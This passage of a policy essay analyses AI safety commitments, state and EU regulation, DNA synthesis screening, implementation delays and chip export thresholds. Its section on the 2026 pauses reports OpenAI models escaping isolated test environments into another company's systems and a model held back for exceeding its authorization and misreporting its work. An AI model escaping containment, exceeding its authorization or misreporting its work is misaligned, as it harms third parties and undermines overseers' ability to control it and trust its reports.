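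In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers that the framework tracks, leaving it to the company's usage rules and misuse investigations. OpenAI also gave safety drills lower priority, on the grounds that continuous testing by attackers was more durable.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its unconditional promise with two lists: what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, and what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix sets out when the company will still delay a very capable model. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

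The appendix contains no firm promise for the case in which a careless rival is close behind, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then. This case is the top right cell of the payoff table, where a company loses the most by taking care.

Conditional promises are not necessarily a bad sign, because a company that takes care as long as others do is following the strategy that sustains cooperation in the repeated game. But for this strategy to work, the company has to see what the others do, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which of its scenarios applies.

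Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low. But even a long laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high, and more powerful models arrived before such trials finished. Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

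The last point is a good reason not to guarantee the safeguards. But under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to stop if the safeguards were not ready. It dropped that promise because it had come to believe that stopping alone could make the world less safe. This may be true, but the payoffs were much the same when it made the promise in 2023.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all safety commitments by AI companies worthless. That would do lasting damage, because rivals who might have matched a promise will discount the next one. Anthropic replies that the old policy pushed it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic also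 sometimes beats its non-binding targets. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October it finished an automated system for finding holes in those filters, almost three months early.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies have recently held back when no law made them, and this is the strongest evidence against the payoff table. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20%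 as much computing power as the work being monitored.

When OpenAI paused, its competitors did not follow. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI with Meta in its headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model in training got past its network isolation and gained limited internet access. This time the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. When training resumed, the models had no internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

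In late September OpenAI also decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told reporters that the model fell short in staying within its authorization and in how it reported its work to users (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors evidently do not always punish caution, although one day's share price is weak evidence.

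These decisions cost money, and they show that companies don't always rush. They are weaker evidence that companies would keep a promise against their own interest. OpenAI stopped after its models had broken into another business, which hurts any company's reputation and invites lawsuits. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra part of the normal course of business. Skipping an update cost the company relatively little because it had released the previous version less than a month earlier. In the table's terms, rushing had become less attractive for reasons that had little to do with any promise.

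OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, using a standard it had written. Its framework calls for halting development of any model with "Critical" abilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI first gave a model that rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, because the model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems. It set stronger safeguards and released Astra the same month, which may be exactly how the framework should work.

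There are also signs of reciprocity. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic answer OpenAI's restraint by holding back its largest models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic's November pause fits that pattern, whatever the motive. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint safety standards body by early 2027. If its members let it inspect their work, it could supply some of the visibility that cooperation in a repeated game depends on, but it would have no power over a company that did not join.

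### When a published framework becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, provides limited outside enforcement. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, these large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, protection of unreleased weights and use of outside assessors. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

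A company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, and California's Attorney General can sue it for a civil penalty. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Every three months, large developers must send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report dangers.

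New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. Anthropic says that the act, SB 53 and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act have begun to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. GovAI describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for all three. So even where companies later weakened their voluntary promises, the promises still gave legislators a text to copy.

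But SB 53 lets each company decide most of what its framework says. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes and explains the change, so a revision like Anthropic's in February can be legal. The law may even encourage modest promises, since a company that commits to more has more promises it can be sued for breaking. Companies have also written separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, while its older Preparedness Framework remains voluntary, and Anthropic has a compliance framework alongside its scaling policy. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may well fall outside the legal duty, though no court has ruled on this.

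No one outside the companies is required to check the frameworks, either. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 left audits out. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted that audits could return under the next governor.

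The Attorney General does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53 by early December 2026. Companies may be complying, or nobody may have looked hard, and after only eleven months it is difficult to tell. In February, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted that the state's emergency services office had not released its official reporting system and was taking reports through a contact address. The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws, but on 18 November California recommended new legislation with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

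### DNA synthesis and the firms outside the scheme

Companies that make custom DNA have a longer history of voluntary restraint. A laboratory sends them a sequence as a text file and gets the physical DNA back. This saves researchers much time but could also help someone build a dangerous virus, so many suppliers screen orders against databases of known pathogens and toxins. If a sequence matches, they check the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, follow a common protocol.

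Jason Gammack, who runs one of these suppliers, calls the arrangement largely an "honor system" (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a paying customer away. A supplier that skips it avoids these problems and may win the order that a careful firm refused. The incentives are the same as in the payoff table, but the consequence is harsher. An AI company that takes care at least makes its own model safer, even if its rivals do nothing, but a DNA supplier that refuses a dangerous order achieves little if the buyer can go to another supplier that doesn't screen. Even if most suppliers are careful, the scheme therefore offers little protection when one capable supplier stays outside it.

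So the careful firms are asking for regulation, as Gammack does. A law would cost them little because they already screen, and it would remove their competitors' advantage. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that Altman, Suleyman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter urging Congress to make screening a legal requirement. They were supporting a rule for another industry, which is easier than accepting one for their own, but the letter did ask for the requirement to cover every manufacturer.

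The US government took a partial step on 5 November 2026, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which draws on a report in *Science*. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify their customers and screen their orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, until about October 2027. It directs federal research money to careful firms, so a supplier that refuses to screen loses a large group of customers.

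The biosecurity experts quoted in the article welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps. It does not bind privately funded researchers or anyone abroad. It covers only new benchtop machines, and encourages manufacturers to take back the ones already in use. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will screen all their customers' orders, but they do not have to. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to make the policy work, has not received enough money for the task. The government had already struggled to meet an earlier deadline of 13 October, when its screening standard was due to shift from flagging sequences that resemble known threats to flagging sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Eleven days before that deadline, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared.

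Only Congress can cover every supplier in the country. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the text needed to close the gap already exists. California legislators have considered a similar bill, AB 1864, but a state law would not cover suppliers that operate elsewhere.

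The European Commission proposed screening requirements in December 2025 as part of a planned Biotech Act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares the American measures with similar efforts in the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. She suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. This incentive applies only to suppliers that hope to sell to American laboratories.

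## How many separate approvals delay a law

A law can bind the developers and DNA suppliers that stay outside a voluntary scheme, but it needs approvals beyond a vote in the legislature. Officials then write the detailed rules, experts settle the technical tests, and governments appoint the people who will apply them. Any of these groups can hold up the rest without opposing the law.

### Seventy clearances in Oakland

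In the 1960s the US Economic Development Administration, a federal agency that funds public works in poor areas, tried to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California. The plan was to build an aircraft hangar and a terminal, then lease the terminal to a company that would expand and hire these workers. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts that almost nothing had happened after several years, even though the agency had the money, local officials seemed to be in favour and there was little open conflict.

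Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) concluded in *Implementation*, first published in 1973, that the causes were ordinary. People had to stick to agreements after making them, and many participants had to approve each stage. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points where somebody had to act before the programme could continue. Several participants often had to agree at the same point, so the programme needed 70 clearances, or separate approvals.

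Suppose that every clearance has the same probability *p* of coming through, and that the outcome of one has no effect on the others. The probability that all *n* of them come through is then

success = pⁿ

For 70 clearances the results are:

| Chance of each clearance | Chance of all 70 |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 49% |
| 95% | about 2.8% |
| 90% | about 0.06% |

A programme that needs many separate approvals can fail even when each approval is very likely and nobody seriously opposes it. If each approval is independent and 95% likely, a programme that needs fourteen of them is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. If each is 90% likely, the same is true of a programme that needs seven.

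But many federal programmes do work, so something in the model must be wrong. The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that the model treats every refusal as final and every approval as independent of the others, whereas officials who are refused usually come back with a changed proposal. If they can make three independent attempts at each clearance, each with a 90% chance of success, all three fail only once in a thousand times. The chance of getting each clearance rises from 90% to 99.9%, and the chance of getting all 70 rises from 0.06% to about 93%.

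Officials can also bundle approvals. If the clearances were grouped into ten packages of seven, and each package had a 90% chance of passing, the programme would have a 35% chance of success without any second attempts. A package may be harder to pass than a single clearance, though, because it brings together the objectors to all its parts. Bowen's other suggestions were to build a bandwagon, so that early approvals make later ones more likely, and to cut the policy down so that it needs fewer approvals.

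If officials in Oakland had sought 70 clearances one after another, at a month per attempt, they would have needed almost six years even if nobody refused. Retries after refusals would have added about eight months on average. Seeking all 70 at once would have been much quicker, but there would still have been a roughly even chance that at least one clearance needed a third attempt, and everyone else would have had to wait for it.

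A delayed rule on a fast-moving technology may no longer fit the technology when it takes effect. At the rate of progress in training methods that Scher and colleagues cite, a compute threshold that took effect two years late would have to be set at one-ninth of its original level to cover models of the same ability.

In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) found that the model's "proof" depends on its assumptions and method of calculation. He also found no empirical basis for its probabilities, and concluded that the model does not fit implementation in general. The lack of evidence for the probabilities is the most damaging point, because a law has about an even chance if each approval is 99% likely and almost none if each is 95% likely, and nobody had measured which figure was closer to the truth. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted the theory to the Oakland story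 after the fact. The formula is therefore no use for forecasting whether a particular law will succeed, but it does give a reason to count the existing approvals before adding another. Bowen's correction gives a reason to expect delay more often than outright failure, and the AI Act is a good example of this.

### Which parts of the AI Act were late

Adoption of the EU's AI Act alone took over three years. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. According to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, changed it considerably, adding a chapter on general-purpose models, and the final version appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

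The rules for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as screening job applicants, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Companies first needed technical standards, national authorities and official guidance.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them accurate, robust and secure, but it does not specify how to test for this. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set out the methods in harmonised standards, which they write at the Commission's request. If a company follows such a standard, authorities must assume it has met the matching legal requirement unless they can show otherwise. This is called a "presumption of conformity". A company may prove compliance another way, but this is riskier and usually more expensive.

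In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline, and the Commission set another. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the drafting committee for EU governments, gives the new deadline as August 2026. The Parliament's research service gives August 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the slides because they date from September 2025. The committee missed both dates for all but one of the standards.

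The slides also give reasons for the delay. The subject was technically difficult, and there were no earlier standards of this kind to build on. Representatives of companies, researchers, consumer groups and charities from more than 20 countries had to reach consensus. Interest in AI had drawn in many experts who had never drafted a standard.

Each standard must go through its own series of approvals. A working group agrees on a draft, and national standards organisations then comment and vote on it in a public enquiry. A second, formal vote normally follows. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission then checks the published standard against the Act, and the standard gains legal effect only once a reference to it appears in the Official Journal.

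In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened this series of approvals. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. The drawback is that fewer people can object before a standard takes effect, and the process for developing standards was already contentious. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to address the transparency of the standards bodies' work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

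CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first standard, which sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, its internal procedures for following the rules. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, so even the one finished standard would have come too late for the high-risk rules' original start date.

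Other draft standards were much further behind in mid-2026. The draft on how AI systems should log their own activity reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, about fifteen months late (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*). The cybersecurity draft reached the same stage more than eight months late (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*).

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the EU AI Act. Several still had not done so six months later, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. This also delayed the independent assessors who check some high-risk systems, because a country can't approve assessors until it has an authority. The European Commission reported in November 2025 that the assessors were late too.

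The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. It missed that deadline, its second miss according to Digital Watch, because officials wanted more time to deal with comments. It published a draft on 19 May and held a consultation until 23 June (Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*). Ten weeks before the rules were originally due to start, companies had only this draft to help them work out whether their products were covered. The final guidelines on transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, were adopted on 20 July, thirteen days before those duties began (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*). In November 2025 the Commission had listed twelve sets of guidelines still in preparation.

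The Commission has used a shorter process for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with companies, academics and civil-society groups, and has not asked for harmonised standards. The code was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties it covers took effect on schedule. It offers less legal protection, since only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity, and it concerns a small number of large developers. Even so, it suggests that a regulator in a hurry should look for an instrument that needs fewer approvals, even if it offers less legal protection.

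No one vetoed the AI Act at any of these stages, but the same multiplication applies to finishing on time. If five independent stages each had an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five would do so is only about one in three. The real stages were not independent, because late authorities delayed the assessors, and a new and difficult subject slowed both the standards and the guidance.

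### The AI Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment needed its own approvals, and the old deadline was less than nine months away. The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Talks with Parliament failed in April, and a second attempt succeeded on 7 May (SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply with no harmonised standard in force.

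The law firm Cooley lists the main changes of date:

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one supervised test environment for AI in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

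The ban on the most harmful practices and the duties on general-purpose models did not change, and on 2 August 2026, as planned, the AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties.

The Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but bring back the risk that the standards will be late. In mid-2026, the logging standard was due to be published on 30 May 2027. If the Commission's review takes about three months, as it did for the first standard, companies will have the final text roughly three months before the rules apply. Another delay like the last one would push the standard well past the new deadline.

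The postponement also has a permanent effect. Under the Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system is exempt from the new duties if at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before the rules apply. The exemption lasts until the company significantly changes the design. A hiring system that first goes on sale in November 2027 may therefore stay exempt for years, although under the old dates it would have had to comply from its first day. Many systems will lose the exemption fairly soon because software companies revise their products often, but the exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid significant design changes.

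### Repair or retreat

In the law's preamble, the legislators blame the delay on late standards, guidance and national authorities, and say that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, agreed in *AI omnibus* (2026), calling the delay "a necessary pause" and saying that compliance was not realistically possible without these in place.

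The new law is also stricter in places. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented. The Commission had proposed letting companies skip registration when they decide that a system in a high-risk area is not high-risk. Legislators kept the requirement and only simplified the form.

European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, criticized the Commission's wider digital package as a rollback of existing protections. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed a pause itself. The American government had also been pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules.

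The Commission's explanation partly supports this reading. It presented the Omnibus as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive, and estimated that it would save businesses, governments and the public €297 million to €433 million. It did no full impact assessment, saying that the changes were technical and left no real policy options to compare. That is hard to accept for a sixteen-month postponement, since there were two obvious alternatives: a shorter delay, or a delay only for the requirements that lacked a standard.

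Some of the changes have little to do with late standards. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. Small mid-cap companies, which are one size above small and medium-sized firms, get concessions that smaller firms already had. Most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, although the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

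The standards were late, and some postponement was probably unavoidable once the summer of 2026 approached without them. But the missing standards do not explain the lighter duties, which look more like a response to companies that wanted less regulation. DIGITALEUROPE wanted more than a pause and complained that the substantive amendments were too modest. The Commission also had some control over the delays. It missed its own deadline for guidance, and the Act let it write "common specifications" as a substitute if the standards bodies were late. The preamble lists those specifications as late too. The Commission could therefore cite a delay it had partly caused as a reason to postpone the rule, which makes its motives hard to judge from outside.

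### Bills that stall in Congress

Unlike the AI Act, most AI bills in the US Congress have not become law. *From Proposals to Enactment*, a study by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin for a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, examined 150 of these bills from 2017 to August 2025. It reports that only 4.23% reached a terminal outcome, meaning that Congress either passed or rejected them, compared with 6.25% of all bills. Of the 150, 89 stalled in committee and another 26 saw no action after their introduction. Three passed, none of them on AI safety.

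The headline number does not match these counts. Three bills passed and one rejected make four out of 150, or 2.7%. Either way, very few AI bills advance, but the same is true of bills on every other subject. At the published rates, about three fewer AI bills in 150 advanced than average, a difference that could easily be chance.

A low passage rate is also weak evidence that Congress fails to act. Members introduce many bills to take a position or start a discussion, with little hope of passing them. Other bills become law as part of larger ones, as the National AI Initiative Act did in the defence bill for 2021. The 150 bills cover deepfakes, jobs, military uses and research funding as well as safety, so the rate does not measure how safety bills have fared.

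The pattern also differs from Oakland's. More than three quarters of the bills stalled in committee or went nowhere after their introduction. A long series of small risks would have spread the failures over many stages, but most of these bills failed at the first one, where a committee chair can stop a bill by not scheduling it. Reintroducing a bill does not help much if the same chair decides each time.

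Khan and colleagues also report that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall (p = 0.027). However, they tested twelve possible predictors, and if none had any effect, at least one would still look this strong more than a quarter of the time. In addition, only four bills reached an outcome. This evidence is too weak to justify advising senators to stop looking for allies.

*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, a larger study by some of the same researchers, suggests the opposite. Khan, Akengin and colleagues analysed 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026 and found that agreement between the parties was the decisive factor in whether a bill became law. The main barrier to a floor vote was referral to a specialist committee, which undercuts their earlier advice that Congress set up dedicated AI committees. Most state bills never reached a floor vote either, but states enacted AI laws at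 eight times the federal rate.

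## Technical definitions that stop fitting the technology

A law has to define what it covers in terms that officials can apply. A customs officer can't tell from looking at a crate of chips how much they would help a foreign army, but can check a number on a data sheet. Companies also need a number, because they have to know whether a product will require a licence before they spend years developing it.

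The number is only a stand-in for the danger. Governments limit fast chips because such chips can train AI models that might help design weapons or plan attacks. Speed may be a good measure of that danger when officials set the limit. It can become a worse one as companies redesign their products to fall just below the limit, or as engineers find ways to get the same ability from less of whatever the limit measures, both of which have happened in AI.

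### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The American chip controls of October 2022 measured chips by their processing performance and by the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. For processing performance, BIS now uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The data rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips sit idle if the links between them are slow.

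A chip came under the new export control if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and its transfer rate was at least 600 gigabytes per second. These thresholds took effect on 21 October 2022, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia's A100 only just met both, with a TPP of just under 5,000 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering one specification. By early November it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. A spokesperson said the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit (Euronews, 2022). Nvidia later modified the H100 in the same way and called the result the H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists both chips under "legal circumvention".

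Nvidia arguably did what the rule was meant to allow, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said it did not want to interfere unduly with trade, and a chip with slower links is weaker. But BIS later concluded that some chips outside the limits were "nearly comparable" to the controlled ones for training AI. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the models that startled Washington in early 2025 mostly on H800s and a later chip, the H20. Nvidia had sold both freely in China.

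The correction took effect on 17 November 2023, almost 13 months after the first limits. BIS dropped the transfer rate and added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The new rule put data-centre chips in two classes:

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
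| Strictest | 4,800 or more | any |
| Strictest | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Second | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Second | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

BIS would normally refuse licences to export chips in the strictest class to China. Exporters could send chips in the second class without a licence if they notified BIS first and it did not object within 25 days. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 now had to be larger than 500 square millimetres to fall outside both classes, and a chip that large is an expensive way to buy that much computing power.

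Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around the new line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (CSIS). Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9, which puts it just outside every row of the table.

The H20's TPP is only 15% of the H100's, yet the Institute for Progress calculates that the H20 is 20% faster at inference (running a finished model). A model generates its answer one piece at a time, and for each piece the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. Memory speed therefore often matters more than arithmetic speed, but the 2023 rule did not limit memory speed. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and can read 4 terabytes a second, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

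When BIS wrote its first rule, inference (running a trained model) was a small part of developing a leading model. By 2025 developers were using it to generate training data and to let models practise on problems, and newer models used more of it by reasoning at length before answering. Three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. On 9 April 2025, almost 17 months after the revised limits took effect, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. It cited the chip's memory and transfer speeds and its possible use in supercomputers (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, 2025).

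Three months later the government said it would approve licences for the H20 after all. In January 2026 BIS agreed to review applications case by case for the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). According to the Compute Law Blog, the new policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Institute for Progress had urged BIS to add memory speed to its limits, and BIS did so in this rule, which made exports easier.

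### Renting the chips instead of buying them

All these limits applied to shipments of chips. A company that rents computing power in a foreign data centre receives only the results, not the chips. BIS had long advised cloud providers that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS did not specify whether this covered renting the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this partly to data centres that served Chinese customers. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips abroad, according to MeriTalk.

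In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons uses (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). An exporter that sees a red flag must ask questions, but a Chinese company training an ordinary chatbot could still rent computing power there.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, three years after the "for an entity" wording, is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or the 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts if its headquarters or its ultimate parent is in one of these places. BIS decides on applications case by case.

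The limit equals 758 H100s. At full speed, that many chips would need about five months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and more than four years to perform 10²⁶. In practice, both would take perhaps twice as long or more. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips from one data centre to train a fairly large model slowly, but not enough to keep up with the leaders.

Several provisions deal with obvious ways around the limit. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work through a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by describing one large cluster as several small ones. If a data centre will not or cannot say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. The control also covers chips already abroad, so an operator who switches installed chips to a restricted use needs a licence for the change (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote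 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to the listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

The rule still has gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the exporter reports it. A Chinese company might also rent just under the limit from each of several unrelated operators, although they would probably count as linked if it connected them for one training run.

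The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law allows every part of the rule, and points out that BIS did not define "significant". If a data centre operator challenges the rule, a court may have to decide whether renting out a chip can count as transferring it.

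### Compute thresholds for models

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for AI models at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. In January 2025 BIS also used 10²⁶ in a control on exporting model weights (Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025)), but it never enforced the control and formally repealed it in the November 2026 rule.

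Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It was also a fair guide to ability when legislators chose it, since the most capable models were usually the ones with the most training. But developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation. If *C₀* is the compute that some ability requires today, and *h* is the number of months in which the requirement halves, then after *t* months it is

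C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

If the requirement halves every *h* months, it falls by a factor of 2^(t/h) after *t* months, so a tenfold fall takes about 3.32 × *h* months. If *h* is 8, that is about 27 months.

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI published a central estimate of eight months for *h*, with a likely range of about 5 to 14. Scher and colleagues use a more recent estimate, a fall to one third each year, which makes *h* about 7.6 months and shortens the tenfold fall to about 25 months. The width of the range matters more than this small difference, because a tenfold fall takes less than a year and a half if *h* is 5 months and almost four years if it is 14. A legislator therefore can't say with much confidence how long a threshold will last.

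If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 7.6 months, an ability that required 10²⁵ FLOP when the AI Act came into force in August 2024 required about 8 × 10²³ by December 2026, far below the Act's threshold. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher than the European one. About two years after one company trains a model just large enough for SB 53 to cover, another could match it with a run that barely reaches the European threshold.

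These figures come from general measures of how well models handle language. The resources needed to produce dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws, may fall at a different rate. Some of the savings may also appear only in very large training runs, so small developers may benefit less than the formula implies.

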